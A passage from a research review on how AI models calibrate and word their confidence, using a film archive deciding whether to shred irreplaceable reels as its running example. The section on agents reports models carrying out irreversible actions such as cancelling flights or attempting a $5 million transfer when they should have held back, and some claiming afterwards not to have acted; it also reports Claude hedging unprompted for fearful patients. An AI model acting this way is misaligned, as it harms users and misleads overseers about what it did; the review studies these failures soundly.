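| Training | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other questions | Right answers, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 59% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 64% |
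| Reward that also scores confidence | 0.14 | 0.31 | 65% |
| The same, after practice with varied confidence | 0.09 | 0.18 | 67% |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made it better at maths but improved its calibration little. When training also scored the model's confidence, its calibration error fell by more than half on maths and by less on other questions.

Even then, the model's confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model can learn only from the confidence levels that it tries. The push towards a given level is proportional to

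π(u − J),

where π is how often the model states that level, u is the average reward it earns there, and J is the average reward overall. If a model states 50% once in 1,000 answers and 90% once in ten, then 50% gets only a hundredth of the push, even when both would improve the reward by the same amount. Before training, fewer than one response in 20 had a confidence below 50%.

The remedy is to train the model to express lower confidence first. The model produces 50 answers to each question. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 for a right answer and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for a wrong one. The training examples include equal numbers of every target, so low values are no longer rare. The model learns its confidence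 from all the answers but its reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

After this training, a model that stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" had a calibration error of 0.16 on maths, compared with 0.09 for one that used percentages.

The error of 0.18 outside maths is still too large for the archive that holds the only copy, because its decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 97%. This kind of reward also requires a known correct answer, which is available for maths problems and trivia, but it may take weeks to establish whether a particular set of scans is complete.

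### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Developers who can't retrain a model can edit its answers instead. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using the model's record on earlier questions, and look up hedges that match the corrected figure. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. If an adviser's "almost certainly complete" has been right 80% of the time, the curator would see something like "probably complete".

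Unlike most such systems, this one stores a range of likely readings for each hedge, so it can distinguish phrases that people interpret similarly from those they interpret very differently. Across five open models, it reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the correction. But the readings came from AI models, not people. If those models treat "possible" as about even odds, as Petridis and colleagues found, the rewritten answer will sound too doubtful to a person, even though another model would interpret it correctly.

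The correction also requires a record of past answers and how they turned out, and irreversible actions tend to destroy the evidence for that record. An archive that shreds its reels after scanning them may never learn that the scans were missing footage. A developer who wants to calibrate a model that advises on film scans therefore has to use records from archives that kept their reels and checked them, and those archives may not have the worst scans.

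## Whether models respond when stakes rise

A well-calibrated model can still give bad advice if it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. As the potential harm rises, it could state a lower confidence, decline to answer, or hold back from an action. Many models answer and act just as readily however much harm a mistake would do. None of the supporters of the three views on wording wants this, though they disagree about whether the stated confidence should fall.

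### Penalties written into the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on exam questions and told them the scoring rule. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and replying "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The models also had to state their confidence. The test, called RiskEval, varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

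Under the threshold formula, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A penalty of 30 gives the model the same choice as the archive with the only copy, where abstaining corresponds to keeping the reels.

Stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is what a fixed scale requires. But the models kept answering almost every question. A model that is 89% sure and answers at a penalty of 100 can expect to lose 0.11 × 100 − 0.89, or about 10 points, while abstaining would lose nothing.

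The table shows how two of the models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so a model that always abstains scores 0 and one that is always wrong scores close to −1.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 89% | 51% |
| Calibration error | 0.50 | 0.48 |
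| Decisions that fit the model's own stated confidence | 40% | 19% |
| Score with the model's own decisions | −0.517 | −0.688 |
| Score with the threshold applied from outside | −0.169 | −0.004 |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues replaced a model's answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. This raised all ten models' scores, Gemini's by about 0.35 and GPT-5 nano's by about 0.68. A developer can do the same in a few lines of code, without retraining the model.

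Even so, both models would have done slightly better by never answering. An external threshold depends on how reliable the model's confidence is, and Gemini's confidence was often above the threshold when it was wrong. GPT-5 nano scored close to zero, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold blocked nearly all its answers.

The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. But models answered about as often when a second version told them to decide based on their confidence and abstain if it was too low. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports similar results for 11 leading models of the time. With penalties of up to 100, these models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

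### Models that do act on their confidence

Other evidence seems to contradict this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, using the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

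GPT-4o now abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it read the questions. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tried, and on 7% when they raised it.

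In the last stage, the models were told to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The models abstained more often as T rose.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differ. RiskEval states a penalty and leaves the model to work out how confident it needs to be, while Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence directly. Abstaining was also easier for their models. It was one of five numbered options, and in the last stage it meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help, whereas in RiskEval it meant leaving a question blank. No model appeared in both tests, so differences between models may also have contributed to the different results.

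Prompt wording mattered a great deal. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold accurately either. According to the rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

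T = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, it was already abstaining half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46%. Even at 100% confidence, it would reach that point at a threshold of 82%. An archive with a threshold of 83% would therefore get no answer more than half the time from an adviser that was certain. It is safer to have the model state its confidence and let ordinary software compare that number with the threshold.

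### Training with a price on mistakes

If models ignore penalties in a prompt, developers can put the penalties into training. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained several copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty, and tested them on competition maths problems.

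With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34%. It was right on 95.8% of the problems it did answer, up from 88.6% but still below the 97% needed for the archive with the only copy. At that archive's ratio of 30 to 1, the cautious model would score about 0.63 − 0.0275 × 30 = −0.2 per problem, slightly worse than never answering.

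Raising the penalty further may not help. On a set of logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

A developer would also need a separate model for each level of risk, which is impractical for a chatbot that advises people about everything from recipes to surgery. So Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. This model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

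Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with this kind of training. They tried four versions on Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions, and none of their changes to the method gave consistent gains. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, and a model can't work out a fact it doesn't know the way it might work out a maths problem.

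Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate checker to judge whether each of its answers was right. The checker let through 31% of answers, compared with 20% for a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, and 14.5% of the answers it let through were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. On a second set of trivia questions, which the checker hadn't trained on, it still beat the filter but did worse than never answering. A checker trained on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, such as whether film scans are complete.

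### Whether newer models do better

RiskEval charges the same penalty for every mistake in a run, but a chatbot answers both trivial and high-stakes questions without being told which is which. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions. AI judges compared the questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a mistake would matter most and least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking agreed fairly well with one made by 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

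Half of the questions had no proper answer, for example because they rested on a false premise, and the model should have declined those. Declining a question that did have an answer cost a fixed amount, C, because the user then had to look for help elsewhere. If L is the cost of a wrong answer, a model should answer when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, or p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

With L = 30, the threshold is 97% if declining carries no penalty but only 90% if it carries a penalty of 2, the value that Lei and colleagues mainly used. Declining to advise the archive is different from advising it to keep the reels, because an archive that gets no advice still has to decide, and may decide badly.

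Lei and colleagues rank each model's responses, keep those above a cut-off, treat the rest as abstentions, and average the value over every possible cut-off. The final score runs from 0, the worst result possible on the test, to 1, the best, so it depends on both the quality of the responses and their ranking.

Newer models answered more questions correctly but didn't reliably score higher overall. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it correctly declined 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Their overall scores were almost the same (0.730 and 0.735). Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of the 20 models, 0.823, only slightly above the older Gemini 3 Flash at 0.813. Extra reasoning made all four models tested with it better at answering and worse at declining, and one of them scored clearly lower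 overall.

Four models also answered under three prompts: one with no extra instruction, one with a hint about refusing, and one with an instruction to assess the risk of each question first.

| Model | No extra instruction | Hint about refusing | Told to assess the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
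| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The hint helped all four models. Telling models to think about the risk worked better than the hint for only one of them, and for two it was barely better than no instruction. A developer who simply tells a model to be careful when the stakes are high can't count on better decisions.

### Frightened patients

Stated penalties are artificial, since real users describe a diagnosis or a dilemma, often with some emotion, and the model has to infer the stakes. In the test where nine models put given probabilities into words, higher-stakes settings had no consistent effect on the words they chose. Two medical studies did find effects, but they suggest that models respond to how a user sounds as well as to what the user could lose.

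In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots simulated patient questions about what number a term such as "rare" or "likely" stood for (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). Some questions concerned a severe condition and others a mild one, and some used anxious language.

Chatbots were more likely to give no number when the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25) or the wording was anxious (odds ratio 4.63). Because these are ratios of odds, the percentage of replies without a number rose by a smaller factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 31% of its replies overall and 38.5% of those about severe conditions, which implies about 23% for mild ones. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, so its rate could not rise much further.

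| Chatbot | No number, all questions | Severe conditions | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Jackson and colleagues found that chatbots were least likely to give a number to the patients with the most reason to want one. When the researchers required a number, severity or anxious wording significantly changed it for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. Severity can justify a change, since severe conditions tend to be rarer, but anxiety can't, because a doctor who calls a side effect "rare" means the same thing however worried the patient is. These chatbots are now long out of date, and they were interpreting someone else's words instead of expressing their own doubt.

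*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and separates tone from stakes more cleanly. It uses the records of 67 patients at an Australian hospital who had a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Surgeons can clip the bulge or fill it with coils, or doctors can watch it. Both an operation and a rupture can cause permanent damage. The hospital's specialists had recommended watching in 49 cases and treatment in 18.

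Narayan and colleagues gave three models four versions of each case: a clinician's summary, the same facts told by the patient, the patient's account with a stated fear of the treatment, and the patient's account with a stated fear of leaving the aneurysm untreated. They ran each version five times and took the majority result. The table shows how many of the 67 cases ended in a hedge, meaning a mixed recommendation or a refusal to commit.

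| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient, neutral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient afraid of treatment | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient afraid of no treatment | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The aneurysm's size, the patient's age and the other clinical facts were the same in every version, so the risks of rupture and surgery were too. Only the speaker and the expressed emotion changed. Claude's 13 hedges therefore can't be a response to higher medical stakes or weaker evidence.

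A patient's fear could justify changing the recommendation, because it may show how strongly the patient wants to avoid an operation. That would raise the loss from operating in the threshold formula. An adviser that reasoned this way would recommend watching the aneurysm more often, or ask what the patient feared most. But Claude recommended watching in 39 cases both with and without the fear of treatment. In ten cases it recommended treatment to the neutral patient but wouldn't commit when the patient was afraid, and it gave no reason for the change.

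Claude also doesn't seem to have hedged more often on the cases it would otherwise have gotten wrong. When it did commit to an answer, it agreed with the specialists 78% of the time if the patient feared treatment and 75% of the time if the patient was neutral, a negligible difference in a sample this small. Lack of hedging was no better a guide to accuracy on the clinician's summaries, where all three models committed to an answer in every case but agreed with the specialists in only 72–75% of them.

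What a patient fears can also affect how certain a model sounds. Gemini used more confident words and fewer hedging words when patients feared leaving the aneurysm untreated than when they feared treatment. It also opened 85% of its replies with sympathy when they feared leaving it untreated. Across all three models, adding fear moved 10 recommendations towards the specialists' choice and 18 away from it.

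Narayan and colleagues attribute Claude's hedging to Anthropic's training method, which they think makes it give too much weight to the harm of recommending a feared procedure. That is a guess, because they compared the models' replies and didn't examine how training produced them. They also tested single messages written by researchers, whereas a real patient could press a hedging model for a clearer answer.

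### Agents that cancel and delete

An agent can do harm without giving advice. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask in the other, for example because two records conflicted or a tool for checking the request was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

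About half of the pairs involved changing something, such as deleting a file or sending money, and the rest only requested information. Agents refused or asked in 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that wouldn't. This suggests that the prospect of changing something makes little difference to whether agents stop. The comparison doesn't isolate irreversibility, because not every change is irreversible and the two groups contained different tasks.

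Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have held back, agents carried out the action and then told the user they had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Newer agents have become much better at checking, but only when they are shown a reason for doubt. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the agent couldn't undo a cancellation. Sometimes two reservations matched that name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search revealed. The table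 shows how often agents went ahead across 16 such tasks.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked, yet many acted anyway. The newest models always opened the second record and then didn't act. They didn't look for a second record when nothing pointed to one, even though a cancellation was just as final in that case.

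The same weakness appeared in a simulated shop that Zhao and colleagues adapted from an existing test. The shop's search tool returned only the first customer whose name and postcode matched, so they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the user. When the tool returned this second customer, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. A tool that required the user's street before revealing any account prevented this, as long as the user gave the right street. Similarly, an archive's shredding tool that requires a reel's catalogue number could protect the collection better than an instruction to be careful.

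Only one of these experiments changed whether the action could be undone. Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that they could reverse the action and gave them a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, which is a sensible response to reversibility. But they mostly failed to tell the user about the doubt. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned it in no more than half of the runs in which they acted.

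Being able to reverse an action is of little use to someone who doesn't know there may be a mistake to reverse. Suppose an agent sends an archive's only copy of the reels to a shredding firm that will return them on request within a week. A mistake loses the archive 2 if it finds out in time and 30 if it doesn't. If the agent always mentions its doubt, and the archive acts on it, the agent needs to be at least 2/3, or 67%, confident before sending the reels. If it mentions its doubt only half the time, the average loss from a mistake is 16 and the threshold rises to 16/17, or 94%. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this experiment on the newest models, so it isn't known whether those models disclose more.

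Agents may also not know what they can undo. Many of their tools carry standard labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but no standard label directly states whether the agent can reverse a step. Waghmare and Sufi used these labels to estimate the reversibility of 481 tools, and the estimates differed from their own draft ratings for 118. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the labels could have proceeded without the human approval that the draft ratings required.

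## What people do when a model says it is unsure

Even when an adviser estimates a probability well and words it clearly, a curator can ignore it and shred the wrong reels. The wording matters only if it leads people to better decisions. Researchers have tested whether it does by showing people right and wrong AI answers, with and without signs of doubt, and recording what they do next.

### Appropriate reliance

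Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and setting aside right advice is under-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a curator may distrust a chatbot but still follow its advice to save time.

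*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures appropriate reliance by comparing how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2. A warning that lowers these figures to 60% and 30% reduces over-reliance, but the ratio is still 2 because people have become more reluctant to follow advice without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

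This measure scores each decision by its outcome, which can mislead when an action is irreversible. The archive with the only copy should keep its reels when the adviser is 90% sure the scans are complete. Nine times out of ten they will be, and the archive will seem to have relied too little on the adviser.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the eight, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

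First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but these effects were smaller and could be due to chance. People who had no AI did best, with 74.2% correct, though the AI in this study was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

The next table shows the share of correct final answers, separated by whether the AI was right about the question.

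| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |

The hedges helped people reject the AI's wrong answers and did them little harm when it was right. But even with a hedge, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The third row suggests that people who had seen some hedges also became more suspicious of answers without one. The evidence is weak, because Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and the group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such pattern. If the effect is real, an adviser that hedges its advice about irreplaceable films could also make a curator doubt its advice about duplicates.

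People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's own limits than people who saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear" (21% compared with 7%). Those who saw the impersonal hedge more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. An adviser that has read only the contractor's log should therefore give that as the reason for its doubt. A few participants thought the AI was hedging to avoid liability or because its makers had restricted medical advice. A system that hedges whenever the stakes are high would give users more reason to think so.

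Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could use an AI's answer or look the question up themselves. They relied on the AI 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's". Few writers would expect the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". An adviser that softens its wording to make a curator slightly more careful can't easily control how much more careful the curator becomes.

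### Longer answers sound surer

People are poor judges of which AI answers to believe when the answers contain no hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

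In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the degree of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the shortest).

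This is a problem for advice that keeps the probability fixed and adds a threshold, a deadline and a list of checks, because a 130-word message that recommends shredding might persuade a curator by its length alone. The extra words in the experiment explained the model's answer and often, when it was unsure, the reasons for its doubt, so a threshold, a deadline or a list of checks might have a different effect. Until someone tests that, it seems safer for an adviser to put the recommendation and probability in a sentence or two and add only what the curator needs to act or check.

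Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by analysing only the responses in which it did. People's estimates of how likely the model was to be right became better calibrated, and they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, and the model's were right 39% of the time.

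### Where to show the doubt

An adviser may be sure that a contractor scanned every reel but unsure whether each scan is complete. A developer could show this by marking the doubtful words or steps instead of hedging the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three such displays with an unmarked answer. They gave 192 people, 48 in each group, eight hard medical questions, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

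| Display | Main effects compared with no marking |
|---|---|
| One uncertainty score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning | Less confidence in their own answers, 43% less link clicking, 28% less web searching |
| Red shading on uncertain words | Agreement with the AI rose from 67% to 73% |

Marking individual words raised people's agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Marking a few words in red may make the unmarked words look safe. The diagram may have made outside checking seem unnecessary. One participant who saw it didn't verify the answer because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

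None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. The displays used different estimates of uncertainty, which weakens the comparison. The shading came from the probabilities of individual words, while the other two used scores the model gave itself. A low word probability may only mean that the model could have phrased something differently, so the shading may have marked the wrong things.

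In the experiment, people did more checking when the AI hedged. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34% of participants said they had based their final answer partly on their own web search, compared with 23% when it had no hedge. About two thirds of those who saw the hedge still didn't search, and the hedge didn't increase clicks on the AI's links.

An expression of doubt can lead people to check a model's answer, but a detailed display of doubt can make them feel that someone already has. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle AI errors and found that the more reliable methods make checking easier, for example by citing sources. A model could suggest that a curator "compare 50 reels with their scans" instead of only saying "probably complete". It can include such a suggestion whether it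 uses a fixed scale or a separate recommendation.

### Three attempts to make people more careful

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people and gave them two logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw one of three changes:

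- a standard reminder to verify the information
- red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an explanation that left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out

All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some of the tests, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. The reminder did improve it on the reasoning questions. On the bean jars, none of the changes improved it significantly, and leaving out the answer cut the share of good advice that had any influence on people from 91% to 67%.

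The table shows results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns apply these rates to the archive, assuming that an adviser recommends destroying the reels and that the scans are complete 90% of the time. If people follow a share r of right advice and a share w of wrong advice, the average result is 0.9 × r − 0.1 × w × L, where the gain is 1 and the loss is L, as before.

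| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Ratio | Result, second copy (L = 2) | Result, only copy (L = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | +0.48 | −1.09 |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | +0.55 | −0.68 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | +0.39 | −0.67 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | +0.45 | −0.59 |

Curators won't behave exactly like people solving puzzles, and some of these differences could be due to chance. But the calculation shows why a general score for appropriate reliance isn't enough to decide how to word advice about irreversible actions. Leaving out the answer and highlighting both make the archive with a second copy slightly worse off than plain advice does, because they discourage people from following good advice. The same changes reduce losses for the archive with the only copy, where following bad advice does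 much more harm. This is the best argument in these experiments for more cautious wording as the stakes rise.

Even so, every figure in the last column is negative, which is worse than keeping the reels, worth 0. With the reminder, the archive with the only copy would break even only if people rejected about 79% of the wrong advice, and they rejected 56%. An adviser that is only 90% sure helps that archive far more by recommending that it keep the reels than by recommending destruction with a warning.

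People also misjudged how well they had done. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. A curator who feels sure after reading a hedged answer may still have weighed the hedge badly.

### Whether declining to answer earns trust

An adviser could also decline to answer when it has little to offer, in the hope that people will take its other advice more seriously. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with imagined financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight decisions. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed "No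 advice available." The other group got advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Declining to give advice made self-rated experts more willing to take the AI's later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that could be due to chance. Experts who got advice every time became less willing to accept it as the session went on, although all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues think experts find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own judgement, so a break makes them more receptive.

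The result may make abstention look better than it is. Each decision had two equally good options, and when one group got no advice, experts in the other were told to take whichever good option they hadn't chosen, which could annoy them. In the last two decisions, accepting the advice also often meant switching from one good option to another. However, some exploratory evidence suggested that experts made better decisions after the AI had sometimes declined to advise them.

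The AI also declined to advise at random, and nobody learned whether its advice was right. A real adviser that declined when it was likely to be wrong might earn more trust over time. This is some reason for an adviser to stay silent on routine questions from a curator who knows film well, but a poor reason to stay silent about the only copy, because "No advice available" would leave the curator without the 90% estimate or the suggestion to check.

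### Whether people get used to hedges

Bo and colleagues warn that their reminder might lose its effect over time, just as users learn to ignore alarms that keep going off for no reason. Their study was too short to show this, since participants typically finished in under ten minutes. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

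Frequent hedging may also discourage people from using a system. In the experiment with medical questions, people who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. An adviser that hedges according to the stakes would hedge nearly everything it told a curator who works only with irreplaceable films. If it used a fixed scale instead, the curator would see doubtful wording only when the evidence was doubtful, so each hedge would at least be informative.

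Sounding too sure also causes problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer, usually with a sign of high or low confidence, and later revealed whether it was right. Trust fell sharply when the answer was wrong, and it fell further after a confident mistake than after a hesitant one. Some of the people they interviewed also misunderstood what confidence meant. One thought "very confident" meant that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

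### How far these tasks are from a choice that nobody can undo

That experiment also comes closest to testing whether stakes change the effect of expressed doubt. The answer concerned house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. People rated answers labelled high confidence slightly more accurate (3.77 out of 5) than answers labelled low confidence (3.62), and the topic made no significant difference to this gap. They were somewhat more sceptical of the medical answer whatever its label.

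These results don't show that people pay more attention to an AI's doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. But participants rated a screenshot about a drug they had no plan to take, and people may be more careful with their own health than with a stranger's question. The three topics also differ in much more than their stakes. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check.

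In the other experiments, participants risked very little. The largest possible bonus for the reasoning questions and bean jars was 26 cents. The financial decisions covered retirement and estate planning, which can be hard to reverse outside an experiment, but nobody's savings were involved. None of these experiments varied whether participants could undo their choice. Tasks in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues list included trivia, mazes, choosing a car and deciding what care a patient in a written scenario needs.

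Real stakes could make people either better or worse at using advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliance depends partly on what people stand to gain or lose, so a curator may well check more carefully than a paid volunteer. But Bo and colleagues had participants think through each question before seeing the advice, which itself discourages over-reliance. A busy curator may ask the chatbot first and never form an independent view.

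Quizzes probably make expressed doubt look less useful than it is for decisions like the archive's. Someone who distrusts the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question still has to pick another, and may know too little to pick a better one. A curator who distrusts "The scans are complete" can keep the reels in the vault while somebody checks, without knowing which scans are faulty.

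## How to test whether irreversibility should change the wording

Existing experiments can't settle whether irreversible actions need different wording. In most of them the worse loss is also the more lasting one, and very few varied whether the choice could be undone. The test proposed here would separate the effect of irreversibility from that of severity, but it has no results yet. One part gives language models several versions of a case with the same evidence and compares their advice. The other gives people advice in different wordings and pays them according to what they decide.

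### Four versions of the archive

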